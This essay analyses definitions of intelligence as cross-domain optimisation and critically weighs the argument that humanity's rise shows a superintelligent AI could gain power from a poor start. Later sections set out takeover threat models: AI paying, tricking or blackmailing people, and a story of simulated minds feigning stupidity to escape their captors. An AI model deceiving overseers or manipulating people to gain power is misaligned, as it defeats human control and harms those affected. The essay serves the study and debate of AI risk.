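# Intelligence as cross-domain optimisation, and the argument from humanity's rise to nuclear weapons

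## What it means to call intelligence efficient cross-domain optimisation

People who study artificial intelligence need a definition of intelligence that covers a person, a chess program and perhaps even biological evolution, without assuming that they all think alike. The AI researcher Shane Legg once collected 71 definitions of intelligence. In a series of blog posts in the autumn of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to steer events towards a goal, through many kinds of cause and effect, using few resources. The definition has lasted because Yudkowsky and others base a larger argument on it, in which humanity's path from stone tools to nuclear weapons is a guide to what a much smarter system could do.

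### Optimisation power in bits

A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements would make a vehicle that runs. The car's designers found one of these rare arrangements. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring how rare they are.

The recipe needs a list of possible outcomes and a goal that ranks them from worst to best. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that came about, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. The result is the chance that a blind pick would have done as well. Because these chances are usually tiny, Yudkowsky takes the logarithm to base 2 and drops the minus sign, which gives a figure in bits:

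$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}$$

A wall with ten light switches has 1,024 possible settings, since each switch can be up or down. If an agent wants all ten up and gets them, only 1 setting in 1,024 is as good, and the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it gets only nine up, eleven settings are at least as good (the ten with a single switch down and the one with all ten up), and the figure falls to about 6.5 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to hitting a target that contains roughly one in a million of the possible outcomes.

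The figure depends heavily on which outcomes are counted as possible and how likely each one is. Suppose two of the switches had rusted in the up position before the agent arrived. Only 256 settings were then possible, so having all ten switches up represents 8 bits. Or suppose the switches are loose, and each one, left alone, ends up raised three times out of four. Luck alone would raise all ten about 5.6 per cent of the time, so the same result represents a little over 4 bits. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) deals with this by using weights that describe how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimising. That is easy enough for light switches, but for the building of a power station nobody has the list of outcomes, let alone the weights.

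One also has to know the goal. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that anyone free to invent preferences can describe any behaviour as a success. For example, a lottery draw looks like a remarkable achievement if the lottery "wanted" those six numbers. Yudkowsky answered that attributing a goal to something is justified only if it improves predictions. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves, so attributing a goal to it is useful. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to doesn't improve the prediction.

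### Crossing domains and counting the cost

Hanson also could not see what separated optimisation power from wealth, since rich people often achieve unlikely things. Measuring optimisation in bits does not distinguish the two. Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits in a single domain are not intelligence, and he meant the words "efficient" and "cross-domain" in his definition to supply the difference.

"Cross-domain" means that the optimisation works across many kinds of problem. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither builds what the other does. A person who watches both can build a dam and use the honeycomb pattern to strengthen it. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was closer to the bee. It examined hundreds of millions of moves a second, but only in chess. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the machine off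 the table. That takes very little optimisation compared with grandmaster chess, but Deep Blue could not have prevented it because it had no model of feet or tables.

Yudkowsky's tiger example makes the same point with higher stakes. People sometimes tell him that a tiger can eat you however smart you are, and he grants this for someone thrown naked into a pit with no chance to prepare. The tiger is a real optimiser. It follows a runner and waits under the tree of a climber, whereas an asteroid nudged off course does nothing to correct its path. But if the person returns with a tank, or just a lump of poisoned meat, the tiger faces a problem outside the range it evolved and learned to handle. A narrow optimiser may be unable to counter an attack from outside its domain, but the attacker has to survive long enough to prepare one, and a tank also requires a steel industry.

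The definition includes the word "efficient" because of natural selection, which works across domains about as freely as people do. It can act on anything that affects the survival of genes, by whatever causal route, and it produced both the bee and the beaver. Yudkowsky nonetheless calls it stupid by human standards, because it gets its results by running millions of experiments on real organisms. He therefore suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

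Blind search shows how much it matters to divide optimisation power by the resources used. The best of a thousand random draws will usually land around the top thousandth, which is 10 bits. Reaching 20 bits takes about a million draws, so twice the bits require a thousand times the trials. Evolution does better than blind search because it keeps what works, but it too advances only by actual trials. An engineer who understands why a class of designs fails can skip all of them. One of Yudkowsky's commenters remarked that if resources aren't counted, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

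Dividing by resources makes the measure account for how little an agent started with. If two agents reach the same outcome, but one had a tenth of the other's tools, the one with fewer tools scores higher. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, then amputating a man's limbs makes him stupid. Yudkowsky replied that it makes him less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

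Another commenter raised a harder case. He wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could make only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle, even though he would be the same man in both places. Yudkowsky accepted the point and said it was part of why he spoke of optimisation *processes*, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. This admission matters because a person's score now depends on whether inherited knowledge counts as part of the agent or as a resource the agent used, and the definition does not settle which.

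The definition also doesn't imply that intelligent agents will beat rivals with more resources. It makes a good result from a poor start a sign of intelligence, but how often such results happen is an empirical question. Yudkowsky wrote that when two equal intelligences compete with different resources, the wealthier one will usually win, and that even a suitcase nuclear weapon requires a few kilograms of matter.

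Hanson thought that "dividing by the resources used" made little sense, and recommended what economists call a production function, which describes how output changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky conceded a good part of this in his follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetical operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are identical, but the minds may not be equally well designed, and Yudkowsky guessed that the 80-bit one was better. Different kinds of resources, such as memory and processing time, also do not convert into each other. Market prices would put them on one scale, but those prices depend on the judgement of whoever sets them, so they do not help in measuring how smart the whole economy is. He ended by calling the division "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial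 ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

A partial ordering is still useful. If the side with fewer resources gets the better result, it ranks higher without any calculation. If the side with more resources gets the better result, the comparison doesn't show which is more efficient. Most contests in history are of this second kind, which is why cases of small forces beating large ones attract so much attention.

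Other proposed fixes also have problems. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) tried bits per second, then noticed that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a defender argued that the original figure already accounts for resource use, because a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing and scores zero. That is true of a system that runs out of time, but the figure still doesn't distinguish between two systems that both finish when one uses far more resources than the other.

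### Small targets that are easy to hit

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to measuring optimisation in bits. He wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to reach if the slope leads away from it or there is no slope.

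A commenter called Toby gave the clearest example of an easier task earning more bits. One program must output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours are the same. Only two such strings exist, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Another program must output ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success earns fewer bits. But a beginner can write the first program in a few lines, while composing the song takes real work.

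Yudkowsky replied that difficulty, optimisation power and intelligence are separate things. The alternating task looks easy because a human mind finds the short program without noticing any effort, but it would be the harder of the two for a searcher that could only submit strings and be told "yes" or "no". He made a similar point about Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once and could then win any number of games by pressing a button. On this view, one should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers with something like natural selection.

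Legg was not satisfied, and I think understandably so. He had been offered a way to quantify the power of a mind, but a trivial program on modest hardware could get an enormous score. The objection seriously weakens the case for using bits to measure minds. It is less of a problem for the full definition, since the alternating program can only alternate. But that defence depends entirely on the term "cross-domain", and Toby asked which domains were to count.

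### Two formal rivals

Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed psychologists' definitions and distilled from them an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number; the agent sends back an action. One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player, who must guess the number of heads, keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

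$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. It stands for "ability to achieve goals".
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
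- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for most.

Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it earns a high reward only in chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and next to nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter think it would score lower than a crude learner that records which actions earned reward after which observations and usually repeats the best. AIXI scores highest. It is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

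AIXI also shows how their measure differs from Yudkowsky's. AIXI is not computable, and even if Kolmogorov complexity were, calculating AIXI's expected rewards accurately would take far too much computation to be practical. Their formula has no term for the computation an agent uses, so two agents that take the same actions get the same score, even if one runs on a laptop and the other on a galaxy of computers. The measure reflects efficiency only to the extent that learning slowly can lose an agent reward.

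The weights have drawn criticism too. Legg and Hutter defend them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a person shown 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights also depend on the programming language used to define "shortest program", and a contrived language can give almost any chosen environment a short program. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if the choice of machine that runs the programs is restricted.

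François Chollet, a French AI researcher, took a different line. He agreed that skill at one task proves little, but he thought that skill at many tasks could mislead in the same way, because a developer can buy it. Either the developer writes the answers into the program or the program practises without limit. OpenAI's Dota 2 system played the equivalent of 45,000 years of that video game and beat top players; once the public could play it, ordinary players found reliable ways to win within days. So Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation:

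$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The average runs over a chosen scope of tasks $T$. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on reaching it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The numerator of the fraction is the generalisation difficulty $GD$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the solution one could not have put together from the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples. The denominator combines the priors $P$, the relevant information the system had at the outset, and the experience $E$, the relevant new information it received during training. Built-in answers and extensive practice both increase the denominator, which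 lowers the score.

Like Yudkowsky's, this is a ratio of results to resources, but the only resource it counts is information. Chollet mentions that efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk could be added, but leaves them out. Whether someone starts with few resources depends on which ones are counted. A castaway with an engineering degree may have almost no tools or materials but a great deal of knowledge. Chollet did not present his formula as the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, says that efficient learning is surely one manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably does not reduce to it.

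### The "no free lunch" objection

All these definitions assume that a mind can be better in general, not just better at particular tasks. The "no free lunch" theorem seems to rule this out. It states that, averaged over every possible problem with all problems counted equally, any two problem-solving methods perform the same, and no better than guessing. In a 2017 essay, Chollet cited the theorem as proof that general intelligence does not exist.

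Yudkowsky replied with a coin-flip example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. The theorem describes the situation of someone who regards every possible sequence of flips as equally likely. After a thousand heads in a row, this person still gives even odds on the next flip, because they consider a thousand heads followed by a tail exactly as likely as a thousand and one heads. They therefore learn nothing from the earlier flips.

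Now assume instead that the coin has some fixed bias, and that every bias is equally likely at the start. Laplace's rule of succession follows. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails,

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a chance of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of 1 in 6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two thirds. Its estimate approaches the coin's true bias as the flips accumulate. If the coin is fair, the estimate soon settles near one half, and the predictions are only slightly worse overall than those made by assuming a fair coin from the start.

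Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting sequences of coin flips. A predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule nearly matches it on that coin after a couple of hundred flips and also adapts to coins with other biases. A human can also spot a repeating heads-tails-tails pattern, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run in full, would detect any pattern that a short enough program can generate. Each predictor does well in more environments than the one before it, counting the environments that the real world tends to produce rather than averaging over all possible ones.

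This seems to me a decisive answer to the essay. Chollet made the same observation about the theorem in his 2019 paper, that it assumes a uniform distribution of problems, which our universe does not have. He kept a weaker and better claim, that human intelligence is broad but still specialised. People cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are good at finding a short route through a handful of points and bad at finding the longest one. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, with difficulty in three, and hardly at all in four. He compares the mind with the body, which evolved for the savanna and can climb Everest but would not survive on Venus.

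Yudkowsky does not deny any of this; he too thinks human intelligence is general only within a limited class of orderly and not very complicated worlds. He and Chollet differ over how much room that leaves. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, notes that people now outfly falcons and outdive whales in vehicles they designed. People reached the deep sea even though their bodies are unfit for it. But a submarine is the work of many people over a long time, and Chollet had allowed for that as well, remarking that people extend the range of their minds step by step by pooling them and adding tools.

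### A ratio that nobody can compute

Yudkowsky admitted from the start that optimisation power can almost never be calculated exactly for real problems. He regarded it as a standard to aim at, much as statisticians use the ideal of perfect Bayesian updating (revising every belief by exactly the right amount on new evidence) without ever achieving it. Legg and Hutter's measure can't be calculated exactly either, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Chollet's formula relies on a closely related quantity.

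Legg and Hutter think this is no reason to change the definition. They draw an analogy with randomness. A random sequence has no pattern at all, and nobody can check for every pattern. But if randomness were defined as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the concept properly and then look for decent tests. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Chollet's substitute was a set of grid puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle comes with about three worked examples, and some of the puzzles are hidden from both the systems and their developers.

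This defence works for a definition that guides research, but less well for one that supports an argument about power. Someone who wants to know whether a smart system could overcome a shortage of factories needs some idea of how far thinking can substitute for factories, and none of the formulas provides one. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, answers that someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. That is true, but people deciding how wide to cut a firebreak do need to know something about how fires spread. For past cases, then, the workable part of the definition is the ranking of who got further and with how much less.

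### One quantity or many

Even ranking minds by intelligence assumes that there is a common property by which to rank them. The best evidence for such a property comes from human testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. Chollet accepts the finding but points out that tests of physical fitness would show the same pattern. Good runners are probably above average at sit-ups, but that doesn't mean that fitness is a single thing or that a fit person can do any physical task.

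Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as using information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, but they go further by denying that this gives a scale. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to sort or weight them. One model might score a system at 3.56 while an equally plausible model gives a very different result. Correlations found among humans do not help much, because they may not hold for other kinds of minds. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls human intelligence "familiar" and that of AI systems "strange", because AI systems are superhuman at some things, poor at others, and liable to mistakes that no person would make. An image classifier can be right about thousands of photographs and then fail on one altered too slightly for a human eye to notice. The paper concludes that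 neither a silly error nor a brilliant test score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

The criticism rules out measuring intelligence with a single number, or placing the mouse, the chimpanzee, the human and the machine on successive rungs of a ladder. Yudkowsky's partial ordering holds up better. It requires only that some minds do better than others with the same means across most of the domains that matter, which can be true without a single scale for all minds. Superintelligence usually means a system with that kind of broad lead, far ahead of people in nearly all cognitive work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a system much less likely than one with exceptional strengths and lasting gaps.

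If they are right, it matters a good deal where the gaps fall. An opponent might exploit a gap by acting in a way the machine cannot understand or counter, as a person can kill a tiger with poisoned meat. Or the gap might make no difference to who controls events, just as bats are far better than people at navigating by sonar but have gained little advantage over us from it.

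## How the argument runs from human history to superintelligent AI

Human intelligence has gaps, but it has given humans control of much of the planet. In the argument from the human rise, this is evidence about what machines could do. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, and he and others have since retold the argument using gorillas, dodos and chess programs as examples.

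The essay starts five million years ago, when predators have teeth and claws, prey have shells, horns and venom, and species keep evolving ways round each other's defences. Then a soft animal appears with no armour, claws or venom. Yudkowsky imagines an observer explaining why it will never achieve much. To cut stone it would need steel, but its body cannot secrete steel, no steel blades lie on the ground, and it cannot get hot enough to melt metal. Its fingers are far too large to handle DNA. It might one day evolve to fly between continents, but that would take at least another ten million years. If the observer saw a film of a nuclear explosion and heard that an animal on Earth had caused it, he would not suspect this one, partly because its body is not radioactive.

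The observer is right about the animal's body, but he mistakenly considers only what it can do directly. People lit fires hotter than any body, smelted metal in them and used the metal to make better tools. He also assumes from past experience that nothing important can happen faster than evolution.

### The premises

As an argument, the story comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control their surroundings on a scale that no other species approaches.
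2. Their ancestors started with weak bodies, no metal and no machines.
3. Intelligence made the difference.
4. An onlooker who knew only the world before humans could not have foreseen the routes they took.
5. A machine could be much more intelligent than any human.

Therefore such a machine could gain great power from a poor start, by routes that people cannot foresee.

The conclusion is only that the machine *could* do this. It does not cover how long the process would take or whether the machine would try.

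Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates premise 1 with Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and an open-pit copper mine. He also gives a physical argument for premise 5. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire hundreds of times a second at most, whereas a computer's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Machines can also fill warehouses, and people can copy and edit them. These differences make the human brain an unlikely upper limit on intelligence, though they don't prove that anyone will build a superintelligence.

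Premise 3 is the most disputed, since many researchers credit cumulative culture more than individual brainpower. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as the ability to steer events adds another difficulty, because it makes the claim that intelligence gave humans control of events nearly a tautology, and a tautology predicts nothing. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world. According to the article, this merges understanding with acting, so any sufficiently intelligent system counts as a world-shaping agent from the outset.

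Carlsmith avoids the problem by using "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He notes that he does not mean "optimization power". On that reading, more intelligence might not bring more power, and premise 3 could be false.

### A program with no hands

Yudkowsky's essay was partly a reply to people who answer warnings about AI by pointing out that a program has no body, as they often do. After listing what early humans, with their soft bodies, could not do, he challenges the reader to explain why an AI would need a robot body before it could do anything interesting over the internet. To the objection that "intelligence is no match for a gun", he replies that human intelligence produced guns. To those who ask how an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans had none either.

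To refute the critic's claim that a mind cannot acquire physical means it lacked at the start, the argument needs only one counterexample. Human history provides one, though it is a better counterexample for a mind that lacks steel than for one that lacks hands, because people made their first tools with their hands.

There is more direct evidence that an AI could act in the physical world without hands of its own. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the book's online supplement, points out that an AI can pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to act for it, and that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not tried to organise them. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases show that software can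 affect the world beyond its server. They are weaker evidence of how much power it could gain, since a crime boss usually has a gang before he goes to prison, and drawing a crowd to a parade does not show that an AI could get a factory built.

The writer Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he compares AI systems to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such AI systems even if each is no cleverer than a human. His argument relies on their numbers and resources, so it doesn't depend on the comparison between humans and other species.

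### Starting from almost nothing

Humanity's rise also shows that it is possible to start with very little and still become powerful. One case is enough to prove this, and humans are such a case because they began with bare hands and eventually built nuclear weapons.

But nobody was trying to stop humanity's rise. Lions ate people, but they did not understand metalworking or organise to prevent it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), points out that an AI seeking power would face governments and large companies that already hold the essential resources and don't intend to give them up. Humanity's rise therefore doesn't show that an AI could gain power against informed opponents.

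In some of the comparisons that supporters use, the winning side does not start out poor. *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, also from the supplement, describes imaginary films made by dodos about the human invasion of Mauritius. In a dodo script, the humans' big brains would come with a hidden weakness, perhaps a fit of existential despair, that let the birds peck them to death. The real humans had no such weakness. This is a fair warning against wishful thinking, but the humans in the story arrive with guns and steel. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from 2025, says that a superintelligence would beat humanity for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one, but the modern army also has its weapons already. Neither comparison shows how a side that starts out weaker would get such weapons.

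Yudkowsky had tried to fill in that part in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. The flickers form a binary message, which stops after 4,194,304 bits (about a month and a half). The next instalment arrives ten years later. Each instalment turns out to be something like a frame of film from a universe with five dimensions of space.

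The scientists work out much of that universe's physics from a few frames. Over millennia they conclude that their own world is a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. They study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid and talk their way onto the alien internet. There they read the aliens' physics papers, solve the local equivalent of protein folding and pay a stranger to mix the contents of some vials he receives by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. This takes half a billion years inside the simulation but only three days in the aliens' world.

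The story is mainly about evidence. Yudkowsky agrees with people who had told him that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is far above what any scientist achieves. Four million bits could in principle single out one possibility among $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$. He concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame, though not yet confirmed. Three equally spaced positions are enough to calculate an acceleration, but checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth. A fast thinker can come up with the right hypothesis early and still have to wait for the evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

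Because the story is fiction, it cannot show that such an escape is likely, but it does show what the escape depends on. The prisoners think about sixty billion times as fast as their captors, whereas MIRI's more recent writing assumes a factor of ten thousand. They have a whole civilisation of scientists. They use the aliens' own laboratories, published experiments and money, and the aliens never suspect them. Their main disadvantage at the start is therefore their narrow channel to the aliens' world, which is already full of things they can use.

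### The gorillas and the size of the gap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compare the position humanity could be in alongside superintelligent AI with that of gorillas today. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people do. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". Bostrom attributes human dominance to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which led to language, technology and complex societies and compounded over time. Carlsmith uses chimpanzees as his example, arguing that if they had been able to build humans, they would have been wise to think carefully first.

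As a warning, the comparison needs little support, because a serious possibility is reason enough for care. But writers also use it to predict that AI will have the kind of power over us that we have over chimpanzees. That prediction requires power to keep rising with intelligence beyond the human level, about as steeply as before, and a single instance cannot establish this. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The large gain in intelligence from mouse to chimpanzee therefore brought almost no control over other species, while the gain from chimpanzee to human brought an enormous amount. This pattern fits a curve that keeps getting steeper, but it also fits a threshold that a species crosses only once.

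In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues for the threshold. He identifies two steps that humans took and chimpanzees did not: acquiring a symbolic language that can express complex ideas, and beginning to improve on the tools of earlier generations. He calls these zero-to-one steps. A species can go from no physics to physics only once, and after that it can only improve its physics. He quotes Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson wrote that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of mind, so they can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

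When someone says that superhuman intelligence must run into some barrier, Yudkowsky usually asks why that barrier did not stop humans from surpassing chimpanzees. He asked Chollet this in 2017, in the reply that MIRI published. Chollet had written that any individual intelligence is limited by its environment. Yudkowsky answered that this is also true of mice, and that it did not stop humans from being much smarter than mice. The question is a good response to claims of a barrier that would apply at every level of intelligence. It doesn't rebut Vinding, who accepts that humans made the leap but gives a reason why nobody can make it again.

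*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents humanity's rise as a cascade rather than a single step. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity went from farming to writing to science, and reached the Moon, while no other species had yet learned to control fire. They expect AI systems that design better AI systems to set off a second cascade. This makes the prediction less dependent on a jump in brain design, but it adds the premise that machine improvements will build on one another at least as well as human ones did. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI could win without a huge lead in intelligence. They think one at the level of a "moderately genius human" could do so, because it could copy itself almost instantly and work without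 rest.

### An air conditioner in 1517

Premise 4 is that people cannot foresee the routes. In the same 2017 reply, Yudkowsky explained why with the example of showing someone from 1517 the design of an air conditioner. A pump squeezes a vapour until it is hot. The vapour gives up heat in pipes outside the house and turns to liquid. A valve releases the liquid into a space at low pressure, where it evaporates and becomes very cold, and the cold pipes draw heat out of the room. The person from 1517 could follow the drawing pipe by pipe and still see no reason to expect a cooler house, because he doesn't know how temperature depends on pressure and the machine begins by making something hot.

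Yudkowsky calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability", meaning that one mind solves a problem with a strategy that another would not recognise as a solution even if it were told the strategy in advance. By contrast, a chess player who misses a winning combination can usually see that it works once someone points it out, because both players know the rules, whereas people in 1517 did not know the relevant rule.

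The example shows that a list of the routes we can think of may leave out the one that matters. It doesn't show that someone with limited means could use the missing route, since a traveller who took the design back to 1517 would still need good pumps, airtight pipes and a suitable fluid. Nor does it show how many such surprises remain. Vinding quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that we can already calculate limits on a computer the size of a solar system, and that we know the speed of light will delay its messages to other stars. But knowing the basic laws does not reveal everything one can build with them, and we still have much to learn about living cells, human behaviour and the flaws in complicated software.

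The example also bears on the claim that the great leap can happen only once. People in 1517 already had language, writing and cumulative technology, yet a large gap in power still opened between them and their descendants, so such gaps do not always require a zero-to-one step. But people in 2017 had five more centuries of accumulated knowledge, not better brains, which supports the cultural explanation of human power at least as well as Yudkowsky's. Using the example to make a prediction about AI requires the further assumption that a machine could do centuries of research in a short time.

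### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls" to explain how someone can be confident of an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. Their example, as given in AI Frontiers, updates Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue. It is an easy call that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat any human, but its moves are a hard call, since anyone who could reliably predict them could play as well as it does.

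The confidence comes from past results. Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. If the opponent's rating is higher by $D$ points, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest that any human has reached, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would be rated around 3600. The difference is 718 points, so Carlsen at his best could expect about 1.6 points from a hundred games, or roughly three draws and ninety-seven losses. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics.

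Vinding instead uses these ratings as evidence that human ability covers a wide range, and that the room above it may be smaller than people imagine. A beginner starts at about 300, so the best human is more than 2,500 points above the worst and only about 700 below perfection. But going by the same ratings, a fairly small gap at the top is enough to make the result of a chess game almost certain.

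In a passage that MIRI quotes, Russell describes the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI adds that the weaker side would fare worse in the real world than in chess, because the real world offers many more lines of attack, and a superintelligence could try several at once and need only one to work.

Lee thinks chess is a poor model. Both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces. Generals lack such information and are regularly surprised. He also notes that a human can match a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it suggests, and that people could likewise ask other AI systems to help them against a rogue one. That defence works only if the other systems are nearly as good and cooperate.

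The analogy is also weaker because the Elo prediction relies on a long record of games under the same rules, and no such record exists for contests between a superintelligence and humanity. The chess example shows that people can sometimes predict a winner without predicting the moves. Whether they can do so in this case depends on how well ability makes up for bad starting conditions outside games. Ordinary chess doesn't measure this, because both players start with equal armies.

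### One case, picked because it succeeded

Human history gives the argument only one example, and not a random one, because only a species that has already become powerful can write about how it did so.

Suppose the share of species with human-like intelligence that go on to dominate their planets is either 90 per cent or 1 per cent. Finding that one such species, chosen at random, had succeeded would be strong evidence for the higher figure, which makes that result ninety times as likely. But if only successful species can ask what the share is, everyone who asks will find that their own species succeeded, whichever figure is right, so on this reasoning the observation favours neither. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, so this simple treatment is open to challenge, but it shows why one success may be weak evidence about the odds.

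Supporters can reply that the existence proof doesn't depend on odds, because anything that has happened is possible, however we came to know of it. They can also point to the variety of successes within the single case. Yudkowsky stresses that "one trick" tamed fire, cultivated wheat, cured smallpox and built aeroplanes, and a run of successes in unrelated areas is harder to attribute to luck than a single success. This is a good reason to think that human abilities cross domains. But the successes all belong to one lineage, and the later ones relied on the earlier, so they are far from independent trials. The selection problem therefore does little to weaken the reply about hands or the proof that a poor start can end well, but it considerably weakens the prediction about the gap.

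### What could count against it

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. It mainly attacks their book's claims about what AI systems will want, but a critic could make the same charge against the claim that an AI could seize power by a route no one can foresee. The critic might show that neither robbing banks nor using a virus would work. If the reply is always that the AI would find some other way, no list of blocked routes can count against the claim.

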